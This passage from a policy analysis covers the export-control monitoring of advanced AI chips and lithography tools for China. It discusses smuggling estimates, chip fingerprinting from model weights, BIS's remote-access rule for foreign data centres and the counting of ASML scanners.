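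Some of the best public evidence of restricted chips in China comes from loan documents. In November 2026 Bloomberg found that Shanghai Shuoyao had offered a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan. The lender's filing included the rack's serial number. Reporters entered it in a public warranty database, which showed that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer, had built the rack. Gigabyte wouldn't say who had bought it. BIS is more likely to get an answer, and the first buyer's name would show where the rack left the legal supply chain.

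The rack is in a Shanghai data centre with ties to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang. Shanghai Shuoyao says it is a service provider to Megaspeed. Another company at the site, Shanghai Kezhan, received an $11 million shipment from Malaysia in May 2025. The customs document listed the goods as "storage chassis", but the product code was for servers. The price was about $264,000 each, which is far too much for a chassis and about right for a server with eight Hopper chips. Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed itself sent hardware there.

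### Estimating the total

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist published one of the first detailed estimates of the number of diverted chips, for the Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS 2025). They found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per listing of separate cards, which implied that around 100,000 H100s were on offer in December 2024. Grunewald and Fist called this data patchy and probably unreliable, because sellers can advertise chips they don't have, and two sellers can advertise the same chips.

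One model uses such evidence to estimate the number of diverted chips by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For each uncertain input, a computer draws a random value from a plausible range. It then calculates the total and repeats the process many times to produce a range of estimates. For 2024, the median was about 140,000 chips, with a 90 per cent range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000.

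Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate adds a second calculation, based on how chips leave the legal supply chain. It starts from a database of alleged diversion cases in 2024 and 2025, totaling about 157,000 chips. Because newer chips are faster, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. The cases come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same unit.

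Supermicro and Megaspeed account for nearly 90 per cent of that. Epoch AI discounts the figures for both, since prosecutors haven't proved most of the allegations and some diverted chips may never have reached China. Its lowest estimate for Megaspeed is zero. The evidence is much stronger in a smaller case involving Hao Global, where a plea deal supports the claim that 1,776 H100s reached China.

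After applying the discounts, Epoch AI divides the result by the share of smuggling it thinks has come to light. Its median for that share is about 25 per cent, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent (a footnote gives 60 as the upper end). The table shows how much the estimate depends on this share, assuming that known cases put 130,000 H100-equivalents in China, which is roughly what Epoch AI's medians imply.

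| Share of smuggling that has come to light | Total smuggled, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 80 per cent | about 160,000 |
| 50 per cent | 260,000 |
| 25 per cent | 520,000 |
| 10 per cent | 1,300,000 |

The detection rate can change the estimated total by a factor of eight, whereas better information about the known cases might change it by a factor of two. Nobody can measure the rate directly, because that would require counting undiscovered schemes. Epoch AI chose its median rate partly by analogy with tax evasion, of which about 25 per cent is detected, and corporate fraud, at about 33 per cent. It argues that smuggling is easier to detect than to stop, since catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier deals. That argument is reasonable, but tax authorities can estimate undetected evasion by auditing a random sample of taxpayers, and no one has done the equivalent for chips.

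The calculation from the Chinese market largely follows CNAS. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes there were between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It also assumes that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through dealers whom journalists could find. This gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents for the two years, compared with 530,000 from the calculation based on known cases. Both calculations are meant to count the same chips, so Epoch AI averages them, giving more weight to the one based on cases. The combined median is 660,000, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

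Two methods give similar answers, which is somewhat reassuring, but the published estimates are less independent than they look. Epoch AI took part of its market model from CNAS, and ChinaTalk based its 2025 estimate on the CNAS figure for 2024. If CNAS misjudged the size of the grey market, the other two estimates may contain the same error.

### 450,000 chips, or half of one per cent?

Tavenner writes that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips may have been smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, citing only "one estimate". The figure most likely comes from Epoch AI, whose median estimate for those two years is 466,000 chips, with a range of 211,000 to 1,086,000. These are the same chips that make up the 660,000 H100-equivalents.

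ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 looks even closer to "over 450,000", but it is in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk counts 378,000 actual chips, so mixing up the units would overstate its chip count by about a fifth. Either way, "over 450,000" is the middle of a very wide range, and most of the chips in it have not been identified by any investigator.

Nvidia gives a much smaller figure. A spokesperson told Tom's Hardware in October 2026 that the diversion found was "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases" and called smuggling a "nonfactor". The spokesperson didn't specify what the percentage was a share of. If it was a share of the "tens of millions" of Nvidia chips that the spokesperson said are in service in approved countries, it could well be right. Half of one percent of 20 million chips is 100,000, and Epoch AI estimates that the Supermicro case, by far the largest to reach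 court, involved about 80,000.

But a count of court cases leaves out Megaspeed, which no prosecutor has charged, and any undiscovered schemes. Epoch AI's figure of 466,000 chips would be about 2.3 per cent of 20 million.

The choice of denominator makes a bigger difference, because a small part of Nvidia's worldwide sales can be a large part of China's computing power. The spokesperson also called smuggled chips "a drop in the bucket" compared with China's domestic compute. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had legally imported or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would then be roughly a third of the country's total, and the low end of its range, 290,000, would be about a fifth.

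### B300s at Chinese internet addresses

The 32 B300s that Lava reported on 22 October 2026 were found in a larger survey. The firm found more than 12,000 chips worldwide through exposed copies of DCGM Exporter, Nvidia's monitoring tool. Of these, 4,724 were at addresses that appeared to be in China, including 374 from the Blackwell generation. About 86 per cent of the Blackwell chips were in groups of eight, as in AI servers.

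The Information reported that the addresses belonged to China Telecom, a state-owned carrier, and Tom's Hardware then described the chips as being in the company's server racks. Lava's post doesn't name the carrier, and an address on a carrier's network may belong to any of its customers. Lava cautioned about rerouted traffic and also warned that its finding doesn't establish an export violation.

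The exposed chip identifiers still make the finding a good lead. If Nvidia or a server maker can match one to a sale, investigators can ask the buyer to produce the chip, which they couldn't do with only an internet address.

### Traces of a chip in a model's weights

In a 12 November 2026 publication from his research group, Unemployment Labs, former OpenAI researcher Will DePue described a way to identify chips from AI models themselves. A model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Before training, software sets them to values that look random but come from a formula. Running the formula with the same starting number, called a seed, produces the same sequence.

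A chip divides this job among thousands of small workers, called threads, in a way that depends on how many processing units it has. In *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, Kasanmascheff gives DePue's simplified example. With 48 workers, the first worker's numbers go into positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40 workers, they go into positions 1, 41 and 81. The order of the numbers therefore shows how many workers there were, which points to the chip. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using* lists 132 processing units for Nvidia's Hopper chips, 148 for the B200 and B300, and 152 for the GB200 and GB300.

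Training changes most of the weights, but some keep their starting values, such as those for symbols that never appeared in the training data. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for one that reproduced these unchanged values. With that many attempts, some will match by luck, so he tested the best matches on weights he had left out of the search. He calculated that the best accidental match would be about 8 standard deviations from chance. The matches for the six main models were between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations from chance.

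All six models pointed to Blackwell chips. They came from Chinese developers in 2026: two from DeepSeek, two from Moonshot AI, and one each from MiniMax and Ant Group. DePue then ran the software on real chips. A B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and an H100 reproduced none. The result was reversed for the older DeepSeek-V3. The Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* reports that he also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had said which hardware they used, and its results matched every time.

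AMD's MI300X, which is also restricted, can produce the same layouts if someone switches off about half of its processing units. DePue ruled this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and considers it very unlikely for the other five models.

Outside confirmation is limited so far. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, whom he doesn't name, checked his results. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* cites a mid-November review that found the public code left out two of the six models and no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

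Even a perfect match identifies only the chip that generated the starting values. A developer could generate those values on one machine and train the model on others. DePue's estimate that the five largest training runs used about 12,000 Blackwell chips assumes that developers didn't do this, and it depends on guesses about how long training took. The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) notes that the researchers aren't confident in their chip counts.

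The weights also don't show where the chip was or who owned it, and Chinese companies could generally rent Blackwell chips abroad legally when these models were made. White House official Michael Kratsios has claimed that Moonshot acquired servers with GB300s and also used GB300s in Thailand, according to Tom's Hardware. Either would leave the same pattern in the weights. Investigators would still need a delivery record, a serial number or a witness to show that someone broke the law.

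The method works only on models whose weights are public, and developers now know about it. A developer that wants to hide its hardware can generate the starting values on an older chip.

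## Controlling remote use of chips in foreign data centres

A cloud company in Malaysia might buy servers and rent them to a developer in Shanghai, who uploads data and a training program and downloads the finished model a few weeks later. Any export licence would name the Malaysian company. A visiting officer would find every chip in place, and the chips would pass a location check.

### Renting before November 2026

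BIS's old advice that renting out computing power fell outside the EAR dates from a January 2009 advisory opinion, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reaffirmed the advice in 2014.

In October 2023 BIS began to require a licence for advanced chips sent to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. BIS didn't say whether this covered a Chinese company that only rented the chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chinese companies therefore appeared free to rent chips they couldn't lawfully buy, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the top ten importers of advanced AI chips. Smugglers probably took some of those chips on to China, so the import figures don't show how much computing power Chinese companies rented.

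In May 2025, BIS warned exporters to treat a cloud provider that trained models for Chinese companies as a red flag for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Ordinary commercial training was still allowed.

BIS now says some of this renting was illegal all along. It reads the 2023 wording as always having covered chips for a data centre where a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than 50 per cent of the computing power. On that reading, if a Chinese company had rented 2,500 of the 4,000 H100s at a site in Johor since 2024, anyone who knowingly supplied those chips would have needed a licence. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. BIS wants companies that broke the rule to come forward, which would give it a record of past rentals,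 but a company that relied on the 2009 opinion has little reason to do so.

### When a data centre needs a licence

Section 744.24 of the EAR, in force since 19 November 2026, applies to future shipments and to some chips already abroad. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5 (China and 21 other countries). This total includes every chip that these companies can use. BIS reviews applications case by case and allows no licence exceptions.

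National Law Review points out that this rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because a chip installed there hasn't been exported. A Chinese company can therefore still rent chips in Virginia without triggering the rule.

The rule uses the EAR's usual test of "knowledge" but adds a presumption. If a data centre's operator can't or won't provide enough information about the centre's customers, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. The presumption applies equally whether the operator is hiding a Chinese client or a local confidentiality law forbids it to name its customers.

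An operator can't avoid the limit simply by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings. Suppose a provider rents a Chinese company 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Jakarta. Each site supplies about 6.3 million TPP, which is under the limit, but together they supply 12.7 million. The sites count as one if they are "linked data centres", meaning that they share resources and workloads as a single system, even if the link is only digital. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power they sell to Chinese customers from the rest. This would also make it easier for an inspector to count.

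It is less clear how the limit applies if two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 chips in the same hall. WilmerHale describes a limit on the total for all covered companies at a site, which this provider would exceed. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), another law firm's summary, refers to computing power supplied to "a" company, which could mean each company has a separate allowance. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could settle the question in a final rule.

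The rule also covers intermediaries. If a Singapore company rents 1,000 H100s and trains a model for a Chinese bank, the bank's use counts even though the bank has no account with the data centre. According to Holland & Knight, the preamble extends this to a customer that provides AI models to a Chinese company. Read literally, that could include a European developer that trains a model on 1,000 rented H100s and sells it to a Chinese carmaker. A chip seller that wanted to be sure would have to ask about the customers of the data centre's customers.

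The licence requirement can also arise years after a sale. If a German operator bought H200s for European customers and later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer, and the operator must apply for a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that sellers who ship without a licence must now warn recipients about this requirement.

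Data centres that were already supplying a "significant" volume of computing power to these companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. The rule doesn't define "significant" here, but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests it probably means anything above 12 million TPP. Operators must have the licence by the deadline, not just have applied for it, and BIS's normal process can itself take 90 days. The stated consequence of missing the deadline is "future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition the licence would lift.

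The one exemption is for commercial recommender systems, which rank products in an online shop or videos in a social media feed. The system must do nothing else, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. Under this exemption, a Chinese video company could rent 5,000 H100s to choose which clips its users see next, but not to generate the clips. This distinction may be difficult to maintain. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) says that the exemption excludes recommender systems that incorporate generative models, so a routine software upgrade could end a customer's eligibility.

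### What BIS can ask to see

A seller gets records of customer checks from the data centre and must be able to give them to BIS. These records should show whether people or companies in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly own or control any customer. In practice, an operator needs each customer's legal name, its owners, the location of its ultimate parent and evidence for each. It also needs to record how many chips each customer can use, or it can't show that it is under 12 million TPP.

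BIS can therefore ask a seller in California for information about the customers of a data centre in Johor, without sending anyone to Malaysia. This is probably the rule's main contribution to monitoring. Before the rule, the seller might have known only the operator's name.

BIS receives some information without requesting it. Licence applications name the parties, and suppliers that rely on the recommender exemption must report doing so. Suppliers also file monthly reports on American-owned buyers in the five newly controlled countries. According to The National Law Review, these reports list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. BIS can add up the TPP by country or by owner.

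The rules for chips going to China itself are stricter in one respect, because the January 2026 policy in the Federal Register requires an applicant to list remote users who are in China or any of seven other countries, or who have a parent company there. Under section 744.24, by contrast, BIS may have to ask a seller for a customer's name if the operator stays under the limit.

All these records depend on what customers tell the operator. They can show that a company called itself a Singapore software firm and what proof it gave, but not what it ran on the chips.

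### How much computing 12 million TPP buys

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so it takes 758 of them, or 95 eight-chip servers, to exceed the 12 million TPP limit, according to National Law Review. At roughly 10 kilowatts each, those servers draw about one megawatt before cooling. BIS's 2025 guidance had directed exporters' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new limit.

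An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so 760 of them could perform about 7.5 × 10^17. The assumption here is that the chips achieve 40 per cent of that speed, or 3 × 10^17, because training programs spend much of their time waiting for data. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, a developer could use 2.3 × 10^24 operations to train a model.

That is a small fraction of a frontier training run. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, which would take the 760 chips about four years. Epoch AI has estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, which would take the chips more than 50 years at the same rate.

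A Chinese developer could train a smaller model, like DeepSeek's V3, at one provider without crossing the limit. DeepSeek reported that training V3, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million hours of chip time on H800s, which have the same processor as the H100 but a slower link between chips. On 760 H800s, that training would take about five months.

The table repeats the calculation for newer chips, using the number needed to exceed the limit.

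| Chip | Number needed | 16-bit operations in 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 758 | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| AMD MI325X | 574 | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| B200 | 334 | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| B300 | 223 | 1.6 × 10^24 |

The B300 figure is lower because the chip's TPP reflects its unusually fast 4-bit arithmetic, which doesn't help a developer who trains with 16-bit numbers. Even if a developer managed to do the whole run in 4-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation, 223 B300s would perform about 9.4 × 10^24 operations, only a quarter of the Llama total.

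The limit restricts how much computing power a customer can use at once, but not how long the customer can use it. A company that ran 758 H100s continuously for two years would get about 1.9 × 10^25 operations, close to Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Few developers would want to wait two years for one model, but the same chips could produce a series of smaller ones.

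### Getting round the limit

A developer who wants 2,100 H100s could rent 700 from each of three unrelated providers. Each provider would supply about 11.1 million TPP, just under the limit, and could truthfully report that. Training one model across all three would be awkward, because the chips have to exchange updates constantly and internet links are far slower than the cables inside a data centre. If the developer did connect them, the three sites might count as linked, but the providers might not know about one another.

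Splitting is much easier for a company that only wants to run a finished model. Each user's request can go to a different site, and the sites hardly need to communicate. The 12 million limit therefore hinders large training runs more than large AI services. BIS could detect splitting by comparing customer records from several providers, but it would have to collect them first, and providers below the limit don't have to apply for a licence.

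A developer could also hide its ownership. A Singapore company with a local director and a nominee shareholder might pass the operator's check, and investigators still haven't established who owns the company that bought Megaspeed. Renting chips is in one respect easier to conceal than buying them, because the shell company needs no warehouse or power supply. The data centre operator may still notice that a customer in Singapore pays from a Hong Kong account or that its engineers always log in from Shanghai. Chinese engineers can also work for a real Singapore company, so these signs are reasons to ask questions but don't prove hidden ownership.

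The third method is to lie about what the chips are used for. A Chinese company could claim the recommender exemption for 5,000 chips and train a language model on them at night. The operator can supply the chips in good faith without knowing what is running on them.

### What usage and billing data could show

A data centre operator can learn something about a customer's work without reading their data. When a developer trains a large model, hundreds of chips usually run near full power for days or weeks, exchange data in a regular rhythm and pause together to save their progress. A recommender system that serves shoppers tends to be busy in the evening and quieter before dawn. If a customer claimed to be ranking products but its chips drew steady power all night for six weeks, the operator would have reason to ask why.

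The customer might have a legitimate explanation, since companies train recommender systems too. A chatbot's power use also follows its users' daily habits, so it could look much like a shop's. Power and network readings are therefore better for telling training from serving than for identifying the kind of model. A customer who expects monitoring can also run unnecessary computations to hide the pattern.

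Billing records are harder to dispute, because the customer has usually paid the bill. If 758 H100s run continuously for 90 days, the bill should cover about 1.64 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is about $3.3 million, a large bill for a software company with six employees and no published product.

But a quarterly total can miss a breach. A customer that used 1,516 H100s for 45 days would receive the same bill as one that used 758 for 90 days, although it had twice as much computing power at once. An auditor would need the largest number of chips allocated at any one time as well as the total hours. Cloud companies normally have this information because they need it to assign chips to customers.

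BIS could ask for such records as a condition of a licence. Summary figures would reveal less about customers than continuous readings, but an operator could falsify them more easily. A private auditor could check the summary against payments and electricity use without passing the underlying data to the government.

### Legal authority and the Remote Access Security Act

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) appears to have its strongest legal position on new shipments, where the exporter can apply for a licence before shipping. BIS calls the data-centre rule "a logical extension" of its existing controls.

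The argument is weaker for chips already in a foreign data centre, because the operator rents out time, the customer receives no hardware, and both companies may be foreign. BIS answers that the chips remain under its authority and that a change of use is a transfer, though its own earlier advice is one of the best arguments against this position. WilmerHale says it is unclear whether the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law that gives BIS its powers, supports every part of the rule.

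The proposed Remote Access Security Act would deal with this by expanding the 2018 law to let BIS restrict foreign adversaries' remote access to controlled technology, including through cloud services. It has some bipartisan support but hasn't become law. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The AI Overwatch Act could provide some of the same authority. Lau and colleagues say the version in the defence package would ban remote access to the most advanced chips.

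A new law on remote access would help BIS in future cases but could weaken its claims about past ones. If Congress passed the law in 2027, a company accused of renting chips illegally in 2024 would argue that BIS didn't have that power then. Much would depend on whether Congress described the law as granting a new power or confirming an existing one.

### Enforcement and lost business

BIS has limited means of punishing a foreign operator directly, but most operators need to buy new chips every few years. BIS can block those purchases, and it can send suppliers individual letters telling them that certain shipments need a licence. The threat works best against a growing cloud company, and less well against an operator that already has all the chips it wants or buys them from smugglers.

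The presumption of knowledge gives sellers a reason to press operators for answers. It may also produce a lot of paperwork of uneven quality, since a seller's sales staff cannot easily verify an operator's statement that none of its customers has a Chinese owner. BIS would have to audit some of the checks to find out whether they are any good, and it is still asking Congress to fund the staff to do so.

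Operators could also lose customers. A company with 800 H100s rented to a Chinese client now has to obtain a licence, reduce the client's share or end the contract. The rule does not exempt American-owned data centres abroad. Other customers may dislike having their ownership details passed to a chip supplier and possibly to the US government. Supporters of the rule can reply that AI chips are scarce enough for someone else to rent the capacity, which is plausible for recent chips in a large market but less so for older ones at a site built around a single Chinese client.

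The effect on monitoring depends on where those clients go. If they apply for licences, BIS will learn who they are and how much computing power they use. If they rent in the United States, American investigators will at least be able to demand records from the operator. If they turn to Huawei chips in China, BIS will have neither the customer files nor the seller's records, and will have to estimate the clients' computing power from what Chinese factories can make.

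## Controlling lithography and other chipmaking tools

To estimate how many AI chips China can make, a government needs to know which machines Chinese factories have. Lithography machines matter most because they determine how fine a chip's circuits can be, and because Chinese companies have found them the hardest tools to replace.

### How a scanner prints a layer

A factory builds a chip in dozens of layers. For each layer, a machine coats a silicon wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. The lithography machine, or scanner, shines light through a mask that carries the layer's pattern, and its optics shrink the image onto the photoresist. The scanner exposes the wafer one small rectangle at a time, moving it between exposures. Another machine then washes away part of the photoresist, and an etching machine cuts the pattern into the material underneath.

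Engineers estimate the finest pattern a scanner can print in one exposure with a short formula:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, so it is roughly the width of a line. The numerical aperture measures how much light the optics can collect. The k1 factor depends on the manufacturing process, including the resist and the mask, and engineers try to make it as small as possible. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, gives the physical limit of k1 as 0.25. A k1 of 0.3 is difficult to achieve but realistic.

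A DUV immersion scanner uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and has a numerical aperture of up to 1.35, which requires the film of water under its lens. With k1 at 0.3, its smallest half-pitch is 0.3 × 193 / 1.35, or about 43 nanometres. A standard EUV machine has a much lower numerical aperture, 0.33, but its wavelength is only 13.5 nanometres, so its smallest half-pitch is 0.3 × 13.5 / 0.33, or about 12 nanometres. Even at the physical limit for k1, the immersion machine could reach only about 36 nanometres.

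### Printing finer lines with more steps

Factories can get past the 43-nanometre limit by patterning the same layer more than once. The simplest way is to print every second line, etch them, and then print the rest in the gaps.

The other way needs only one exposure to multiply the lines. The factory prints a set of lines, coats them with a thin film, and etches the film away everywhere except on the lines' two sides. It then removes the original lines, leaving two thin walls in place of each. Doing the same to those walls produces four lines for each original one. If the first lines are 86 nanometres apart, centre to centre, the spacing falls to 43 and then to 21.5.

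TSMC and SMIC, China's largest foundry, both reached the 7-nanometre generation this way without EUV, according to SemiAnalysis. The "7" is a trade name and doesn't measure any part of the chip. SemiAnalysis says the tightest wiring in TSMC's next major generation could also be made without EUV. Its lines are 28 nanometres apart, which is above the 21.5-nanometre limit.

All this takes a lot of extra work. The film method produces only long parallel lines, so the factory needs further exposures to cut them into a circuit. If an immersion scanner needs four exposures for a layer that EUV prints in one, a scanner that exposes 300 wafers an hour finishes only 75 an hour for that layer. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says in Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker* that memory makers are replacing repeated patterning with single EUV exposures because single exposures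 cost less.

Each new exposure also has to line up with the pattern already on the wafer, and the alignment error is called overlay. For the immersion model ASML now ships to China, helioscapitalpartner's investment blog post *China DUV Risks For ASML* gives an overlay of 2.5 nanometres when one machine prints over another's work. That is about 6 per cent of the width of a 43-nanometre line but 18 per cent of a 14-nanometre one.

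Extra steps also reduce yield, the share of working chips. If a factory adds 30 steps and each leaves 99 per cent of the chips undamaged, only 74 per cent survive. Actual yields are trade secrets, but SemiAnalysis reported rumours of poor yields on advanced Chinese chips, especially large ones, which would include AI processors. The investment blog puts these yields at around 50 per cent, citing unidentified reporting, so the figure deserves little weight.

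Low yields make chips expensive, but a government willing to pay can still get a lot of them. TrendForce's *U.S. Think Tank Flags DUVi Loopholes as China Pushes Toward Advanced Chips* (2025) summarises a CNAS report arguing that China could use repeated patterning at a large enough scale to narrow its computing power gap with the United States.

### From physics to a licence test

The US limits on scanners come largely from *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, which BIS issued in October 2023. An exporter first checks the wavelength of light the scanner uses. The control list covers any scanner with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, including EUV machines.

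If a machine uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres or longer, the exporter calculates its resolution with the formula above, using a k1 of 0.25. This entry covers the machine only if the result is 45 nanometres or less. An immersion scanner is covered because its result is 36 nanometres, but a dry scanner, which has air under the lens and a numerical aperture of about 0.93, isn't covered because its result is 52.

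The remaining restrictions depend on overlay, the alignment error between printed layers. The rule uses the error when a machine prints over its own earlier work, which is smaller than the error when it prints over another machine's. If the error is 1.5 nanometres or less, the US entry applies to all of China. If it is between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres, the restriction depends on whether the machine is going to an advanced factory. The overlay values in the table are approximate manufacturer's specifications.

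| ASML machine | Overlay on its own work | Position for China |
|---|---|---|
| EUV models | Not needed for the test | None delivered |
| NXT:2000i, 2050i, 2100i | 0.9 to 1.4 nm | Restricted for the whole country since late 2023 |
| NXT:1970i, 1980i | 1.6 to 2.0 nm | US restriction for certain advanced factories; Dutch licence needed since September 2024, but sales have continued |
| Dry DUV models | Not needed for the test | Outside these limits |

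The 1980i falls outside the stricter limit by about a tenth of a nanometre, but its resolution is the same as that of the restricted models. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an investigation of the five largest toolmakers by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that Chinese orders for the 1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the 2050i and 2100i dropped to zero. SMIC and others can use the 1980i to make 7-nanometre chips, though probably with much lower efficiency and yield.

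### The other tools

Repeated patterning shifts much of the work from scanners to other machines. Deposition tools lay down films, sometimes one layer of atoms at a time, and etching tools carve them. Coating tools spread the photoresist. Inspection tools look for defects, and metrology tools measure the width and position of the lines. A factory needs the position measurements to correct overlay error.

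US rules control exports of more than three dozen types of tools and components to anywhere in China, according to the Select Committee. A wider group, including cleaning tools and ion implanters, needs a licence only when going to certain factories. The committee calls much of this group "node-agnostic", meaning the same machine is useful for both old and new generations of chips.

Location tracking wouldn't detect an owner switching a 1980i scanner from 28-nanometre car chips to AI chips, because the scanner can stay where it is. To make the switch, the owner has to change the masks and the production recipe and probably buy more etching and deposition tools.

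A company can also move a machine between its own sites. TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* notes that companies could buy equipment through an unlisted factory making older chips and then adjust its use within the group. In *Protecting the Foundation*, his testimony to Congress, former White House and State Department official McGuire (2025) says that several new SMIC sites described as 28-nanometre factories appear to be working on more advanced chips, though he doesn't set out the evidence.

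Purchases can shift quickly to companies that are not yet restricted. The Select Committee found that between 2023 and 2024, sales by Lam Research, a US maker of etching and deposition tools, fell by about $900 million to Chinese companies that were already restricted and rose by about $2 billion to companies that the United States restricted later. The committee doesn't accuse Lam of breaking any law, but it suspects that the second group was doing the first group's work. If so, a monitor who tracked only the listed companies would have mistaken growth in the trade for a decline.

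How much a monitor can learn from these other tools depends on whether China still has to import them. McGuire says that US and allied companies hold the whole market for metrology and inspection tools, and for advanced lithography, etching and deposition tools. Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* reports that Chinese chipmakers have made striking progress in replacing foreign etching, deposition and measuring tools. The two accounts can't both be entirely right. If Nikkei's sources are correct, a count of imported etching machines will increasingly understate what a Chinese factory can do, while a count of imported scanners will remain useful for longer.

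### Why tools are easier to track than chips

ASML sold 418 lithography machines worldwide in 2024, few enough to list individually, whereas Nvidia sells millions of processors a year. Five toolmakers (ASML, Tokyo Electron and the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) account for 80 to 85 per cent of the market for all chipmaking equipment, so a government can get most of the sales records from them. ASML alone accounts for about 83 per cent of the lithography market.

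The machines are also hard to hide. Even an immersion scanner, which is smaller than an EUV machine, needs a clean room and careful installation. It can work only in a chip factory, and there are few places to build one secretly.

Unlike the buyer of a smuggled rack of AI servers, who may never contact the seller again, a scanner's owner usually has to stay in touch with the manufacturer, because the factory needs the manufacturer's spare parts, software and engineers after installation. ASML expected to have more than 1,600 employees in mainland China by the end of 2023, and it had 12 warehouses and a repair centre there, according to TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023). Shen Bo, the company's China president, said customers often phone his staff at two or three in the morning.

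Chipmakers in China have ways around this dependence. Independent engineers, some of them former lithography specialists, install and calibrate upgrades for older DUV machines in China without ASML, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*. ASML's service records may therefore be a poor guide to those machines' current performance.

### How many ASML machines China has

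Press figures for how many of ASML's DUV machines are running in Chinese factories differ widely. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the number at more than 300, while TMTPost puts it at almost 1,400.

The larger number comes from Shen, who said that by the end of 2023 ASML would have installed nearly 1,400 lithography and metrology machines in China since its first delivery in 1988. So that total includes measuring equipment, as well as scanners more than 30 years old, some of which have presumably been scrapped.

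The smaller number can't include all of ASML's machines, or even all its DUV machines. The Select Committee found that 59 per cent of the lithography machines ASML sold in 2024, or about 247, went to China. In 2023 the share was 44 per cent of 449 machines, or about 198. Those two years alone total roughly 445.

IO+'s figure of more than 300 does fit a count of immersion machines. McGuire says that China bought 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022, and 90 in 2024. For 2023, applying the committee's figure of 45 per cent to ASML's worldwide sales of 125 gives about 56. That makes about 180 in four years. Another 120 or more from before 2021 and after 2024 would bring the total above 300, which is plausible given how much China has bought since. However, IO+ doesn't explain who did the counting, and its second article, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), refers more loosely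 to "over 300 ASML systems".

The 300 machines are the better starting point for estimating AI chip production, because the others can't print the finest layers. The figure of 1,400 is closer to the number of machines ASML might have to service, but it is now too low, because ASML's 2024 sales would have raised the total installed since 1988 above 1,600.

A third number, 600 machines in China by 2025, is a mistake. Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* (2023) carries a correction from ASML that the figure was the number of machines it hoped to make each year for customers worldwide.

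### What a service engineer can see

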